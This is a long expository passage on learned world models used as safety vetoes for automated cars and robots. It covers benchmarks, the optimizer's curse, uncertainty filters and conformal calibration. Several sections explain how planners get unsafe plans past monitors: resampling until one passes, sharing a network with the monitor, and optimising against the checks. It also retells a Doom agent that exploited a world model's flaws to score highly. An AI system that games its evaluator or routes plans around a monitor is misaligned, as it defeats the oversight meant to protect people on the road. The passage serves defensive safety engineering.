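The predicted outcomes don't depend strongly enough on the action, though. Across the 13 actions, they typically had only about 65% of the spread of the real ones. This is a serious weakness in a veto because it makes dangerous actions look more like safe ones, even when the average error is reasonably low. The models were worst at predicting the minimum time to collision, which would be the most useful quantity for a safety check. Khanzada and colleagues advise against using it as a filter on its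 own.

The predictions were still good enough to improve the ranking. Khanzada and colleagues scored each outcome for distance from other road users, progress and comfort. The model picked the best of the 13 actions in 39% of the 87 test scenes, whereas the expert's action was the best in only 13%. But the model's choices left the car an average of 3.3 cm closer to other road users than the expert's did. The difference is tiny and may be noise, but the result failed a test the researchers had set in advance.

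They then tried to add a guard. On 88 validation scenes, they measured how far the model overestimated the distance to other road users, and found that covering about 95% of the scenes required a safety margin of 7.5 m. With that margin, the guard rejected all 12 alternatives in every scene and always fell back on the expert, which a car on the road would not have. A 7.5 m margin would also rule out most city driving, where cars routinely pass within a metre or two of each other.

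*BranchDrive* doesn't report how often a model misses a crash, because its collision labels had not been independently validated. *Neuro-Symbolic World Models for Counter-factual Safety in Automated Driving* (ICML 2026) comes closer to addressing this. Its benchmark starts from a logged state in the MetaDrive simulator, goes through the waypoints and speeds a planner could have chosen, and records whether each would have been safe over a short horizon.

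A model trained only on positive examples reached a very low validation loss, the usual sign of successful training, but still classified many dangerous candidates as safe. Training that also scored violations of explicit safety rules substantially reduced these missed hazards. A team that selects its model by validation loss could therefore choose one that misses the hazards a veto is meant to catch.

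### Following the command

A rollout can show the effect of an action only if it depicts that action. In the crash tests of *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models*, the rollouts in which the imagined ego vehicle stopped early did not depict the action being tested.

Baraldi and colleagues describe ACT-Bench, a 2024 benchmark that measures whether the generated video follows the commanded action. A separate network estimates the ego vehicle's path from the video, and the estimate is compared with the command. This detects a car that stops early, as long as the estimator works on generated images. The shuffling test in *BranchDrive* instead detects a model whose predictions don't depend on the action. A model can pass both tests and still predict the behavior of other road users incorrectly.

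Baraldi and colleagues also catalogued faults in generated scenes. They scored six video models from 1 to 4, where 4 means realistic. Five of the models generated driving scenes and one generated robot scenes.

| What the criterion covers | Example of a fault | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Visual quality | a truck with an odd shape | 2.2–2.6 |
| Temporal consistency | a car suddenly appears from the back of a truck | 1.8–2.2 |
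| Traffic adherence | a truck crosses as the lights change from red to green | 1.9–2.7 |
| Physical conformity | a car abruptly changes direction, and traffic lights float | 2.3–3.0 |
| Condition consistency | a robot ignores part of its instruction | 3.0–3.2 |

The low scores for temporal consistency are the most worrying for a safety check, because a car that appears from nowhere can cause a false alarm and a pedestrian who disappears becomes a missed hazard. An odd-shaped truck may do no harm if it is in the right place.

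The high scores for condition consistency measure how well each video matched a written description, so they don't show whether a model can follow a path given in metres. Traffic adherence is also an imperfect goal, because real drivers sometimes run red lights. A model whose traffic always obeyed the rules would score well but never warn of a driver who broke them. Other AI models assigned the scores, and Baraldi and colleagues regard human judgement as more reliable.

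### Does the imagined traffic react?

An action's effects include other people's responses. If the ego vehicle pulls into a lane, the driver behind may brake. Some video models can't show this, because they receive the future paths of all the other vehicles as an input. If those paths come from a recording, the driver behind carries on as though the ego vehicle had never moved over. A check built on such a model would raise false alarms in dense traffic, where merging depends on others making room.

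*BirdDreams* (Seo, Seo and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that has to predict the other vehicles itself. From a single camera image, it simultaneously generates a camera video and a simplified bird's-eye-view video of the scene, and the two parts of the network exchange information throughout. The camera video contains details such as the colour of a traffic light. The bird's-eye-view video uses plain shapes and a fixed scale, so vehicles that overlap in the camera video appear separately and a given distance covers the same number of pixels everywhere.

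The map also helps the model follow the commanded path. To show the ego vehicle moving 5 m forward, the system shifts everything on the latest predicted map 5 m back. To show a turn, the system rotates the map. The result shows how the scene would look if only the ego vehicle moved, and the model uses it as a guide when predicting how the other vehicles move. After each short stretch of video, the system repeats the process with the newly predicted map, so a car that has begun to brake is still braking in the next stretch.

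Seo and colleagues report that BirdDreams follows commanded paths more faithfully than earlier driving world models on two real driving datasets. Human judges also found the surrounding traffic more realistic in BirdDreams than in a comparable model without the map. In one example, the ego vehicle cuts into a lane and the vehicle behind slows down.

Realistic reactions are valuable in a simulator, but in a veto they can hide danger, for much the same reason that braking can look dangerous in the logs. Drivers tend to pull out when they have judged that the other car will let them in, perhaps because it has left a gap or its driver has waved, so in the recordings pulling out is followed by others yielding. A model that does not detect the wave can learn that pulling out makes others yield, and the veto will then allow the car to pull out in front of a driver who has no intention of slowing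 down.

BirdDreams faces this risk too, because it learns how drivers react from recordings in which each driver took only one action. A judge who watches a car brake in the imagined future cannot tell whether the real driver would have braked. A fairer test would run the same scene with several ego actions and traffic that can respond, then compare how often the model's drivers yield with how often the real or simulated ones do. *BranchDrive* has the right structure for this test, though its reactions come from simulated traffic. Until a model passes such a test, a cautious check could also roll out each plan with nobody yielding, and treat any plan that is safe only if others brake as a risk.

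## What happens when the planner picks the future that looks best?

When a planner picks the future with the highest predicted score, that score tends to be too optimistic. A plan can score highest because it is good or because the model overestimated it, and picking the highest score selects for both. This happens even if the world model's rollouts follow the commanded action, its simulated traffic reacts realistically, and its errors average zero for every candidate plan.

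### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect in decision analysis. Analysts estimate the value of several options, such as ways to develop an oil field, and recommend the one with the highest estimate. Even if each estimate is right on average, the estimate for the recommended option is too high on average.

The same arithmetic applies to candidate trajectories. Suppose every candidate would pass a pedestrian with a gap of 1.0 m. The model's errors in predicting these gaps are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.4 m. The planner picks the candidate with the largest predicted gap.

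| Candidates | Average overestimate of the winner, in standard deviations | Predicted gap of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.0 m |
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.3 m |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.6 m |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.0 m |

The values for three and ten candidates come from Smith and Winkler, as reproduced in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019). The value for 100 is half the average distance between the highest and lowest of 100 normal draws. *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (Cook, 2026) gives that distance as 5.015 standard deviations.

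In this example all the candidates are equally good, so the planner loses nothing by choosing the one that looks best, but the predicted gap for that candidate is too large. A veto that requires a gap of 1.5 m would reject the typical candidate, yet with 100 candidates to choose from, it would nearly always accept the one the planner picks.

The overestimate shrinks when the candidates' true values differ. In a correction to their paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) give figures for three options with evenly spaced true values. When the spacing is one standard deviation of the error, the overestimate is 0.54 standard deviations and the best option is chosen 73% of the time. Doubling the spacing reduces the overestimate to 0.21 standard deviations, and the best option is then chosen 92% of the time.

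Unequal errors are more dangerous for a car. Suppose the model correctly scores a familiar braking plan at 0.60. An unfamiliar swerve should score 0.50, but the model's error on it has a standard deviation of 0.20. The swerve then outscores braking 31% of the time. If the planner considers ten such swerves with independent errors, at least one outscores braking 97.5% of the time. The planner therefore tends to choose plans whose scores are least reliable, even though the model isn't biased towards any of them.

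### SAFER's two propositions

*SAFER* states the problem formally for a planner that uses a world model. Let J(a) be the score the model predicts for candidate a, and J\*(a) the score it would really earn. The model's error is e(a) = J(a) − J\*(a). Let â be the candidate the planner chooses and a\* the truly best one.

The planner chose â, so J(â) is at least as high as J(a\*). Writing each predicted score as the true score plus the error, and rearranging, gives

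J\*(a\*) − J\*(â) ≤ e(â) − e(a\*)

The left side is the regret, the amount of true score the planner loses by not choosing the best candidate. The regret is therefore at most the size of the error at the chosen candidate plus the size of the error at the best one. This is the paper's second proposition.

The first follows by averaging. Which candidate is truly best doesn't depend on the model's mistakes, so if the errors average zero for every candidate, e(a\*) averages zero and drops out:

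E[e(â)] ≥ E[J\*(a\*) − J\*(â)] ≥ 0

On average, the planner overestimates its own choice by at least as much as the choice costs it.

Suppose the model scores the braking plan at 0.57 instead of its true 0.60, and the swerve at 0.68 instead of its true 0.50. The planner chooses the swerve, so its regret is 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10, which is within the bound of 0.18 + 0.03 = 0.21.

SAFER's planner scores 135 candidates at a time, but the bound depends on the errors at only two of them. A low average error over ordinary driving therefore gives little assurance if the chosen candidate is unusual. The bound can't serve as a live check because the true scores are unknown while the car is driving. The first proposition also assumes an unbiased model. Survivorship bias violates that assumption, and for dangerous candidates the curse adds to that bias.

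### The curse in driving planners

*Test-Time Trajectory Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026) starts from evidence that the set of candidate paths often limits a planner's performance. It uses a trained scorer as a reward to search for better paths outside that set.

A larger search finds better paths, but it also finds more paths that the scorer overrates. *DriveTTO* (2026) separated the two effects by enlarging the candidate pools of six planners. For all six, the best path in the pool improved, but the path that a single scorer selected got worse. For the four planners with published figures, the PDMS of the best path rose by 0.4 to 1.5 points, while that of the selected path fell by 1.5 to 1.9.

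A scorer can also select worse paths when the type of candidate changes. *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026) compared two scorers, one matched to a planner's initial proposals and the other to its refined trajectories. The paths selected by the first scorer had an average PDMS of 94.4 when it chose from the initial proposals, but only 93.5 when it chose from the refined trajectories. The second scorer's selections averaged 93.9 from the initial proposals and 94.7 from the refined trajectories. These differences are small, but they suggest that improving a planner can make its existing scorer select worse paths.

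### Ten chances to slip through

Misses add up within a single decision, just as they do over a whole drive. If a monitor wrongly passes each unsafe candidate with an independent probability of 10%, the chance that at least one of ten passes is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

To bring that back to 10%, the monitor would have to limit how often it passes each unsafe candidate to about 1% of the time. In the pedestrian example, this means raising the required gap from about 1.5 m to 1.9 m, which also rejects more safe plans.

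A monitor's errors are rarely independent, because all ten rollouts start from the same sensor data and usually come from the same model. If the monitor either passes every unsafe candidate in a scene or rejects every one, the chance that at least one passes stays at 10% however many the planner submits. In a hypothetical case between this and full independence, the monitor misses the pedestrian in 5% of scenes and passes every candidate. In the other scenes its errors are independent, at a rate that keeps the overall figure for a single candidate at 10%. At least one of ten unsafe candidates then passes about 45% of the time.

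Errors shared across candidate actions reduce the bias that comes from picking the best-looking future, but they are harder to catch. When the monitor fails to detect a pedestrian, it misses her for every candidate, so trying another one can't reveal her.

The worst arrangement is to keep proposing plans until one passes. The table compares this with allowing one attempt and using a safe fallback if it fails, assuming the monitor passes 90% of safe plans and, as before, 10% of unsafe ones, with independent errors.

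| Share of proposals that are unsafe | Chance of executing an unsafe plan, one attempt | Chance, resampling until one passes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 10% |
| 90% | 9% | 50% |
| 99% | 10% | 92% |

In an easy scene, resampling soon finds a safe plan. In a scene with almost no safe plans, it usually continues until the monitor mistakes an unsafe plan for a safe one. The latent shield of He and colleagues has this weakness because it tries other actions until one appears safe.

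In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found the same limit in language models that write computer programs and resample until one passes a set of tests. Extra attempts can't reduce the probability that a wrong program passes, so accuracy has a ceiling no matter how much computing power is available. When wrong answers were penalized, the best number of attempts was often below ten. A driving filter could likewise allow a few attempts and then brake if none passes.

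### The game without fireballs

The agent that exploited Ha and Schmidhuber's world model in 2018 played a scene from the video game Doom. Monsters throw fireballs across a room, and the score is the number of time steps the agent survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute). The world model learned the game from 10,000 rounds of random play. A search algorithm then adjusted the agent's 1,088 parameters to make it survive as long as possible inside the model, without playing the real game.

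In early experiments, the agent found a way to move that kept the imagined monsters from firing at all in some rounds. When a fireball did begin to form, the agent could move so that it vanished. Moving this way does not have these effects in the real game. The agent also had access to the model's internal memory, which made it easier to steer the model into states where its predictions were wrong.

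Ha and Schmidhuber then varied the model's temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into each prediction.

| Temperature | Score in the imagined game | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the lowest temperature, the agent's score was almost perfect in the imagined game but no better in the real game than the 210 scored by an agent that moved at random. The monsters in the imagined game never fired at that setting, whatever the agent did, so it had no reason to learn to dodge.

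Raising the temperature, which added randomness to the model, brought the fireballs back and made the model's quirks harder to exploit. Too much randomness made the imagined game so hard that the agent learned less, and its score in the real game fell again. Finding the best temperature was possible only by testing in the real game. Equivalent tests for a vehicle are much harder to arrange, because the hazard may be a pedestrian.

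*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) retells the case alongside others in which agents exploited bugs in hand-written simulators. A programmer can often patch such a bug once someone notices it, but a learned simulator's flaws are spread through a neural network. In robotics, *WoVR* (2026) warns that policies trained in imagined video can also learn to exploit errors that look like success.

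### Counting on the other driver

A planner can be too optimistic even when its world model is right, because it may treat a chance outcome as one it can choose. *Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (Villaflor, Huang and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with two actions. The first earns 10 or −10 with equal probability, and the second earns 6 or 4. A planner that searches for the best predicted outcome takes the first action because it could earn 10, although that action earns 0 on average and the second earns 5.

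The driving test was a simple simulation in which the ego vehicle follows another car along a straight line. Half of the time, the car in front brakes hard at the last possible moment, stopping just before the 70 m mark. Otherwise it speeds away. Nothing indicates in advance which it will do. The ego vehicle can brake at only 1 m/s², so it needs 50 m to stop from its top speed of 10 m/s. It therefore has to leave enough room before the car in front brakes or speeds away.

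The planner considered several ways for the ego vehicle to drive (i) and several ways the world could respond (j), and predicted a return R for each combination. Villaflor and colleagues compared two rules:

worst case: choose the i with the highest value of min over j of Rᵢⱼ

best case: choose the i with the highest value of max over j of Rᵢⱼ

The worst-case planner finished every trial without a crash, while the best-case planner succeeded in 69%. Both used the same kind of world model, which had learned that the car in front might brake or speed away. If the best-case planner crashed only when the car in front braked, it crashed in about 60% of those trials.

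Caution barely lowered performance in this test. The worst-case planner's average return was 78.5, compared with 78.6 for the best of the controllers that had supplied the training data. But the test had only two relevant futures, and one was clearly worse. On varied CARLA routes, the worst-case planner's driving score was 68.5. A method without worst-case planning scored slightly higher, at 70.4, after the researchers tuned its target return by hand.

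### What the remedies cost

A more accurate model helps, but *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that accuracy alone can't remove the problem. In the paper, a model is exploitable if it ranks one way of acting above another that is actually better. When an agent can vary its behaviour continuously, every imperfect model is exploitable, except in trivial cases such as a model that ranks everything correctly despite its errors. The proof covers worlds with finitely many states and actions, and it doesn't show that the ranking errors are large or that a planner will find them.

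The paper also derives a horizon within which large reversals can't occur. If the reward per step lies between 0 and 1, a sufficient condition is

horizon < √(ε / δ)

Here ε is the largest reversal the designer will tolerate, and δ is the largest share of probability that the model assigns to the wrong next states. With ε = 1, the limit is 10 steps if δ is 1% and 5 steps if δ is 4%. At ten steps a second, the longer limit is one second, less than the 1.5 s of warning a car needs at 50 km/h.

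Smith and Winkler's own remedy is to treat every estimate with scepticism and pull it towards what is typical. With normal distributions, the corrected score is

m + k × (score − m), with k = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

where m is the average true score of such plans, τ is the spread of their true scores and σ is the typical size of the model's error. Take m = 0.60 and τ = 0.10. An unfamiliar swerve with σ = 0.20 and a score of 0.85 drops to 0.65. A familiar path with σ = 0.05 and a score of 0.75 drops only to 0.72, so it now wins.

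The correction needs a trustworthy σ for each candidate, and Ben-Haim asks where the required probabilities would come from. If σ is the same for all candidates, the correction doesn't change their ranking, but the corrected score is still useful for a veto, which compares it with a fixed limit.

Judging each plan by its worst sampled future is simpler, but it reverses the curse by selecting the model's most pessimistic mistakes. If 2% of the rollouts of a safe plan wrongly show a crash, ten independent rollouts have an 18% chance of including at least one false crash, and fifty have a 64% chance. *StressDream* (2026) instead steers a video model towards bad outcomes that are still plausible under the model, and favours actions that are robust to them. Each imagined future takes several minutes to generate, so a car couldn't use the method while driving. *HaWMPO* (2026) takes a similarly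 cautious approach to training robots, penalising the parts of a rollout that the model has largely made up.

The model's errors stay small when the planner stays close to familiar actions. *SAFER* always includes among its candidates a plan learned by imitating an expert, so the best candidate's predicted score is never lower than that plan's. This guarantee applies only to predicted scores, so the planner can still choose a swerve that the model overrates.

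Such caution can lower a planner's return, and in an emergency the familiar action may also be wrong. In Villaflor and colleagues' test, an earlier planner, Trajectory Transformer, never crashed when it kept to likely actions, but its return was 58.8, hardly better than the 58.0 of plain imitation. Allowing it less likely actions raised its return to 67.3 but caused crashes in 8% of trials.

With fewer candidates, the planner has fewer chances to pick a path that the scorer has wrongly rated highly, but it can also lose the plan the car needs. In *Distill to Think, Foresee to Act* (2026), going from 64 to 512 candidates raised the PDMS from 90.6 to 91.5, with most of the gain coming by 128. This seems to conflict with *DriveTTO*, where larger pools made the selected path worse. A likely explanation is that extra candidates help while they add manoeuvres the scorer can judge, and hurt once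 they mainly add chances for scoring errors. The right number of candidates would then depend on the scorer, and a developer would have to measure the selected paths as well as the best paths in the pool.

### When the planner and monitor share a network

A second check can catch a plan that was chosen because the planner's scorer rated it too highly, provided the check doesn't make the same error. If the scorer and a separate monitor each miss 10% of hazards independently, only 1% of hazards get past both. In *DriveTTO*, selecting with two scorers instead of one raised the PDMS by 1.5 to 2.3 points in the enlarged pools, roughly as much as enlarging the pools had lowered it. The PDMS is an overall driving score, so this gain doesn't show how many collisions a second check would prevent.

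Much of the benefit of adding a monitor disappears if it shares a network with the planner. Suppose a shared encoder fails to detect the pedestrian in 8% of hazardous scenes, and the planner and monitor each make enough independent mistakes to reach a 10% miss rate. Both then miss about 8% of hazards, so adding the monitor cuts the miss rate from 10% to about 8%, a reduction of only a fifth.

SAFER is exposed to this problem because its risk head and the part of the network that predicts the return use the same imagined latent states. If a pedestrian vanishes from those states, the plan looks both fast and safe. The risk estimate can still correct a planner that gives speed too much weight, but it can't account for a hazard that is missing from the rollout.

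Separate networks can also fail together. Two models trained on the same driving logs may share a survivorship bias, and two models that use the same camera both lack a view of what is behind a parked van. A more independent monitor would use different training data, including crashes, and preferably a different sensor. It would also need extra computing power and add false alarms. If two models each wrongly reject 10% of safe plans, their errors are independent, and either can veto a plan, together they reject 19% of safe plans.

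If the planner trains against the monitor's outputs, or searches for plans that pass both checks, it is optimising against both. If each check independently misses 10% of unsafe plans, an unsafe plan has a 1% chance of passing both, but there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 unsafe plans will. To keep most of its value, the monitor should check only a few finished plans and have no part in the search that produced them.

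## Can the model tell when its forecast should not be trusted?

A car could avoid many bad decisions if it used its world model only where the predictions are reliable. To do that, it needs an estimate of the model's uncertainty. The usual method is to draw several rollouts and see how much they differ, but this detects only some of the uncertainty.

A pedestrian standing at a kerb may step out or stay put. A model trained on thousands of such scenes still can't predict which, but it can learn how often people step out and show both outcomes in realistic proportions. Statisticians call this aleatoric uncertainty, and more data doesn't remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge. If the training drives contain no standing water, for example, the model may treat a flooded road as wet asphalt and show the car braking normally in every rollout. Recordings of floods would reduce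 this uncertainty.

Drawing more rollouts reveals the uncertainty about the pedestrian but not about the flood. All the rollouts come from the same model and share its mistake about water, so even if fifty of them agree, they can all be wrong.

### Real outcomes outside the imagined range

Even on ordinary roads, rollouts tend to differ too little. *DriveOddsBench* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven video world models on 200 moments from recorded drives in US cities, generating 16 futures per moment with each model. Each moment has only one recorded future, so the true probabilities are unknown, but the models can still be tested by ranking the real future among the generated ones. If a model's futures follow the true probabilities, the real future is like a seventeenth draw from the same distribution. When all 17 are ranked by, say, the gap to the car in front after four seconds,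 the real gap should be the smallest or the largest in 2 cases out of 17, or 11.8%.

The real outcome fell outside all 16 imagined outcomes in 28% of cases for Orbis 2, the best model, 51% for Vista, and 61% for the worst model. In one case, picked to show the failure, the car in front slowed until it was 10.2 m away, but in all 16 futures from the Epona model it was between 20.7 and 31.9 m away. Epona and DrivingWorld tended to place the car in front too far ahead, so a veto based on their forecasts would miss hazards. Three other models, including Vista, tended to place it too close.

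The models also had to predict the ego vehicle's motion, and their largest errors were in that prediction. A safety check supplies that motion as an input, so these percentages may overstate the problem for a model used to veto plans. They are still a reason to distrust a check that approves a plan when none of its 16 rollouts shows a crash.

### Disagreement within an ensemble

An ensemble is a set of networks that learn the same task from the same data but start from different random settings. The networks end up with similar predictions where data are plentiful, but their predictions can differ where there are no data to constrain them, so disagreement can serve as a sign of epistemic uncertainty.

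Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, built a filter called UNISafe on this idea. Training several copies of a whole world model is expensive and unstable, so they kept one world model and added five or ten small networks that predict its next latent state. Each network outputs an average and a spread. The disagreement is

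u = H(all predictions pooled) − average of H(each prediction)

where H is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. Subtracting the networks' own spreads removes the aleatoric part. For two networks with the same spread σ and averages d apart, the version of entropy that UNISafe uses gives

u = −ln[ (1 + exp(−d² / 4σ²)) / 2 ]

Suppose two networks predict where the car will be after braking for one second on a flooded road. Their mean predictions are 1 m apart, and each has a spread of 0.5 m, so u is 0.38. Two other networks predict where a pedestrian at the kerb will be in three seconds. Their mean predictions are also 1 m apart, but each has a spread of 2 m because she may or may not walk, so u is 0.03. With a threshold of 0.2, the filter rejects the plan that enters the water. The plan to drive past the pedestrian goes on to the ordinary safety check, which can still reject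 it.

### Setting the threshold

UNISafe sets its threshold by conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past errors to set a limit for the next one. Suppose a developer compares nine past forecasts with what happened and finds that the model overestimated the gap to another road user by 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9, 1.2 and 2.0 m. If the next case resembles these nine, its error is equally likely to rank anywhere among the ten, so it has a 10% chance of being the largest. If the developer subtracts 2.0 m from every predicted gap, the real gap will be smaller than the result at most 10% of the time. Subtracting 1.2 m instead raises that limit to 20%. With N past cases and a permitted error rate α, the margin is the error in position (1 − α)(N + 1), rounded up, counting from the smallest.

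Seo and colleagues applied this to disagreement instead of distance. For each recording held out from training, they found the level of disagreement that 95% of its steps stayed below, then ranked the recordings by that level. With 500 recordings of a simulated car and α at 5%, the threshold was the 476th smallest level. For a real robot arm they had only 30 recordings, so they settled for an α of 10% and used the 28th smallest.

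This procedure limits how often the filter flags familiar situations. It does not measure what share of unfamiliar situations the filter catches, because the developer has no examples of those to calibrate with.

### Treating the unfamiliar as a failure

UNISafe adds the disagreement to the safety margin from which it computes the safety value:

margin = min{ ℓ(z), κ × (ε − u) }

Here ℓ(z) is the usual margin to a known failure, ε is the threshold and κ is a positive constant. The margin turns negative when u exceeds ε, so the filter treats an unreliable prediction like a crash. Because the safety value depends on the worst moment ahead, the filter also avoids states from which the car could no longer avoid unfamiliar territory. At 50 km/h, with a reaction time of half a second, an ideal filter of this kind would start braking about 21 m before the floodwater, while the car is still on a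 road the model can predict. A filter that checked only the present step would not react until the car reached the water's edge.

The disagreement has to be measured over the step from one state to the next, because the predicted state can look normal by itself. In one example, an imagined car drove towards a danger zone missing from the training data, and the world model moved it instantly to a safe place elsewhere. In a test with such a zone, a detector based only on how familiar each state looked caught 56% of the unsafe states, whereas UNISafe caught 95% and correctly identified 93% of the safe ones. The result depended heavily on the threshold, and raising it by 0.3 cut the share of unsafe states caught to 43%.

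In a harder simulation, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. Seo and colleagues ran each filter from 1,000 starting positions.

| Filter | Failed | Succeeded | Ran out of time | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 58% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 30% | 68% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 20% | 72% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe with plain variance | 18% | 54% | 28% | 51% |

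UNISafe cut failures by a third compared with a filter that considered only known failures, but it replaced about five times as many actions. The rise in unfinished attempts from 1% to 8% suggests that some of those replacements were unnecessary, but we can't tell how many. The method in the last row measures disagreement by the variance of the networks' averages and ignores each network's own spread. It had slightly fewer failures than UNISafe, but more than a quarter of its attempts never finished.

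The arm still failed in one attempt out of five with UNISafe. On the real arm, the researchers replayed 50 recorded action sequences that had made a Jenga tower collapse. UNISafe prevented more of the collapses than the filter for known failures did. None of these tests involved traffic.

### Agreement on a wrong answer

Networks trained on the same data can also make the same mistake. This happened in Cao and Bansal's slippery-patch simulation, where UNISafe let the car hit an obstacle. Every network had learned from recordings made without the patch, so their disagreement stayed low everywhere, including on the patch. They all predicted the same position, but the car had already gone farther.

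Cao and Bansal instead measure the error directly. At each step, their filter compares the latent state the world model predicted with the one inferred from the new camera image. The filter uses recent errors to set a radius around the next prediction, then takes the lowest safety value within that radius. When the car slid further than predicted, the radius grew and the filter steered the car away in time.

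An adaptive form of conformal prediction sets the radius, using the update

new α = old α + λ × (target − miss)

where a miss counts as 1 if the latest error fell outside the radius and 0 otherwise. A lower α means a larger radius. With a target of 10% and λ at 0.05, a miss lowers α by 4.5 percentage points, and a step without a miss raises it by 0.5. The long-run share of misses approaches the target even if conditions change, but slowly. With these values, the guaranteed share can still be 19 points off after 100 steps, which is ten seconds at ten steps a second. Cao and Bansal also cap the radius to keep the filter from considering impossible scenes.

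This method reacts only to errors that have already happened. It works well when the car meets a patch of ice some distance before a bend, but on a flooded road the first large error may come only once the wheels are in the water.

### Confidence for each part of a video

Video world models are usually too large to run in several copies. *World Models That Know When They Don't Know* (Mei, Yin and colleagues, 2025) instead adds a small network that takes the video model's internal features as input. This network estimates the probability that each small patch of the generated video is close to what the camera will show.

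The confidence estimator was trained to minimize (q − y)², where q is the stated confidence that a patch is right and y is 1 if the patch turned out right and 0 if not. This penalty is lowest on average when the stated confidence matches the actual probability of being right. If a patch is right 70% of the time, stating 0.7 gives an average penalty of 0.21, while stating 1.0 gives 0.30.

In tests with robot arms, the confidence map marked as doubtful both a carrot that appeared from nowhere and the area hidden behind the arm. Over the whole test set, higher confidence tended to go with lower error, but only weakly, with correlations of −0.37 and −0.17 for two versions of the method. The theoretical guarantee holds only for scenes like the training data, although the map also picked out errors in scenes with unfamiliar objects and lighting. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and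 Preventable* (2026) looks for similar warning signs in a world model's existing parts, without adding another network.

Deciding whether to veto an action requires more specific information than the model's confidence in its predicted image. If the road beside a parked van stays empty 99% of the time, a well-calibrated model should be about 99% confident in showing it empty, but the veto depends on the 1% of cases in which something enters the road.

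### What a stated error rate leaves out

A conformal guarantee applies to the average error rate over all the cases the car meets. If 2% of those cases are flooded roads, a margin that fails in every flood and in 8.2% of the other cases still has the guaranteed overall error rate of 10%.

Mootz and colleagues measured such a gap in a simulation where a planner steers a ball through a maze with a block in it. They set three filters to miss 2% of hazardous actions.

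| Where the filter gets its information | All hazards missed | Block hazards missed | Safe actions refused | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The planner's world model | 1.8% | 15.3% | 30% | 39% |
| A world model also trained on safety labels | 2.1% | 11.6% | 32% | 32% |
| A separate safety encoder | 2.1% | 2.9% | 16% | 72% |

The filter that relied on the planner's world model met its overall target while missing hazards from the block about eight times as often. The camera images showed the block, but the latent state no longer represented it. Mootz and colleagues confirmed this with 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, which made the same action dangerous in one scene and safe in the other. The filter classified both scenes the same way in every pair. It was also too cautious elsewhere. Without any filter, the planner reached 72% of its goals.

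The guarantee also no longer holds when new cases differ from the calibration cases. Mootz and colleagues calibrated on random actions and left actions proposed by a planner to future work, although a planner tends to choose plans that its model scores too highly.

Other road users can also change the distribution by reacting to the car. If a developer adds a 2 m margin and the car starts slowing down earlier near crossings, pedestrians who used to wait may now walk, so the old errors no longer describe the new situation. Binny (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, calls this an endogenous distribution shift, proposes recalibrating after each change in the car's behaviour, and gives conditions under which the process settles. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) combines such updates with a more robust form of conformal prediction, and *When Environments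 Shift* (2026) uses a robust form for conditions that differ from training. These methods still require assumptions about how conditions or reactions can change.

The choice of which quantity to calibrate also matters. In AnySafe, the guarantee covers the measure of similarity to a forbidden image. Agrawal and colleagues then apply the same threshold to the learned safety value, assuming the errors in learning it are small.

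### Hidden hazards

A parked van with nobody in sight is an ordinary scene, so the models in an ensemble will make similar predictions, and the prediction errors will stay small until someone steps out from behind the van. As in the left turn with a blocked view, the model has to represent the chance that someone is hidden there as well as the most likely future, an empty road. Ma and colleagues point out that better calibration can't recover a hazard that the model leaves out.

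Kim and colleagues call this a prediction gap, meaning that the sensors show a failure once it happens but give too little information to predict it. For their robot with the opaque bottle, they used 50 recorded spills to calibrate the filter to miss about 12% of them. The camera-only model underestimated the risk so much that its filter had to step in whenever the predicted chance of a spill reached 2%. For a model that also had a touch sensor, the threshold was 24%. Calibration brought both filters close to the target, with 7 of 50 full bottles spilling in each case, but the camera-only filter also stopped 82% of the harmless movements with empty bottles, compared with 40% for the filter with touch.

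A car that treated every parked van as hiding a pedestrian would have a similar problem. With half a second to react and firm braking, it would have to slow to about 32 km/h when 10 m from the van's edge, and to about 20 km/h at 5 m, to stop before reaching anyone who stepped out there. It would have to drive very slowly along a street lined with parked cars. As an alternative to such worst-case assumptions, *Don't double it* (2026) presents a model that estimates which hidden areas are likely to be occupied, so that a planner could slow down more for some than for others.

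The problem is easier when the car saw the other road user before losing sight of them. *BeyondSight* (Papais et al., 2026) describes a planner that keeps a hypothesis about where a hidden road user is. In the paper's example, an earlier planner, SparseDrive, drops a road user as soon as another vehicle blocks the view, and plans a path that crosses the one the hidden road user takes. BeyondSight plans a path that leaves more room. This memory does not help with a pedestrian who was hidden from the start.

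Extra sensors can help even if only the training vehicles carry them. Kim and colleagues trained a model that took ordinary camera images as input but also had to predict infrared images. Its filter lifted the wax pan off the heat in all 20 trials without using an infrared camera. But because the filter couldn't observe the temperature, it intervened earlier than necessary and at less consistent times.

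### When stopping isn't safe

A car that rejects a forecast still has to choose an action. The wax experiment also shows that a system can detect danger and still fail to escape it. On average, the filter trained only on ordinary images took over before the wax overheated, but its fallback policy then usually left the pan on the hotplate. That policy had been trained inside the same world model that predicted the danger incorrectly.

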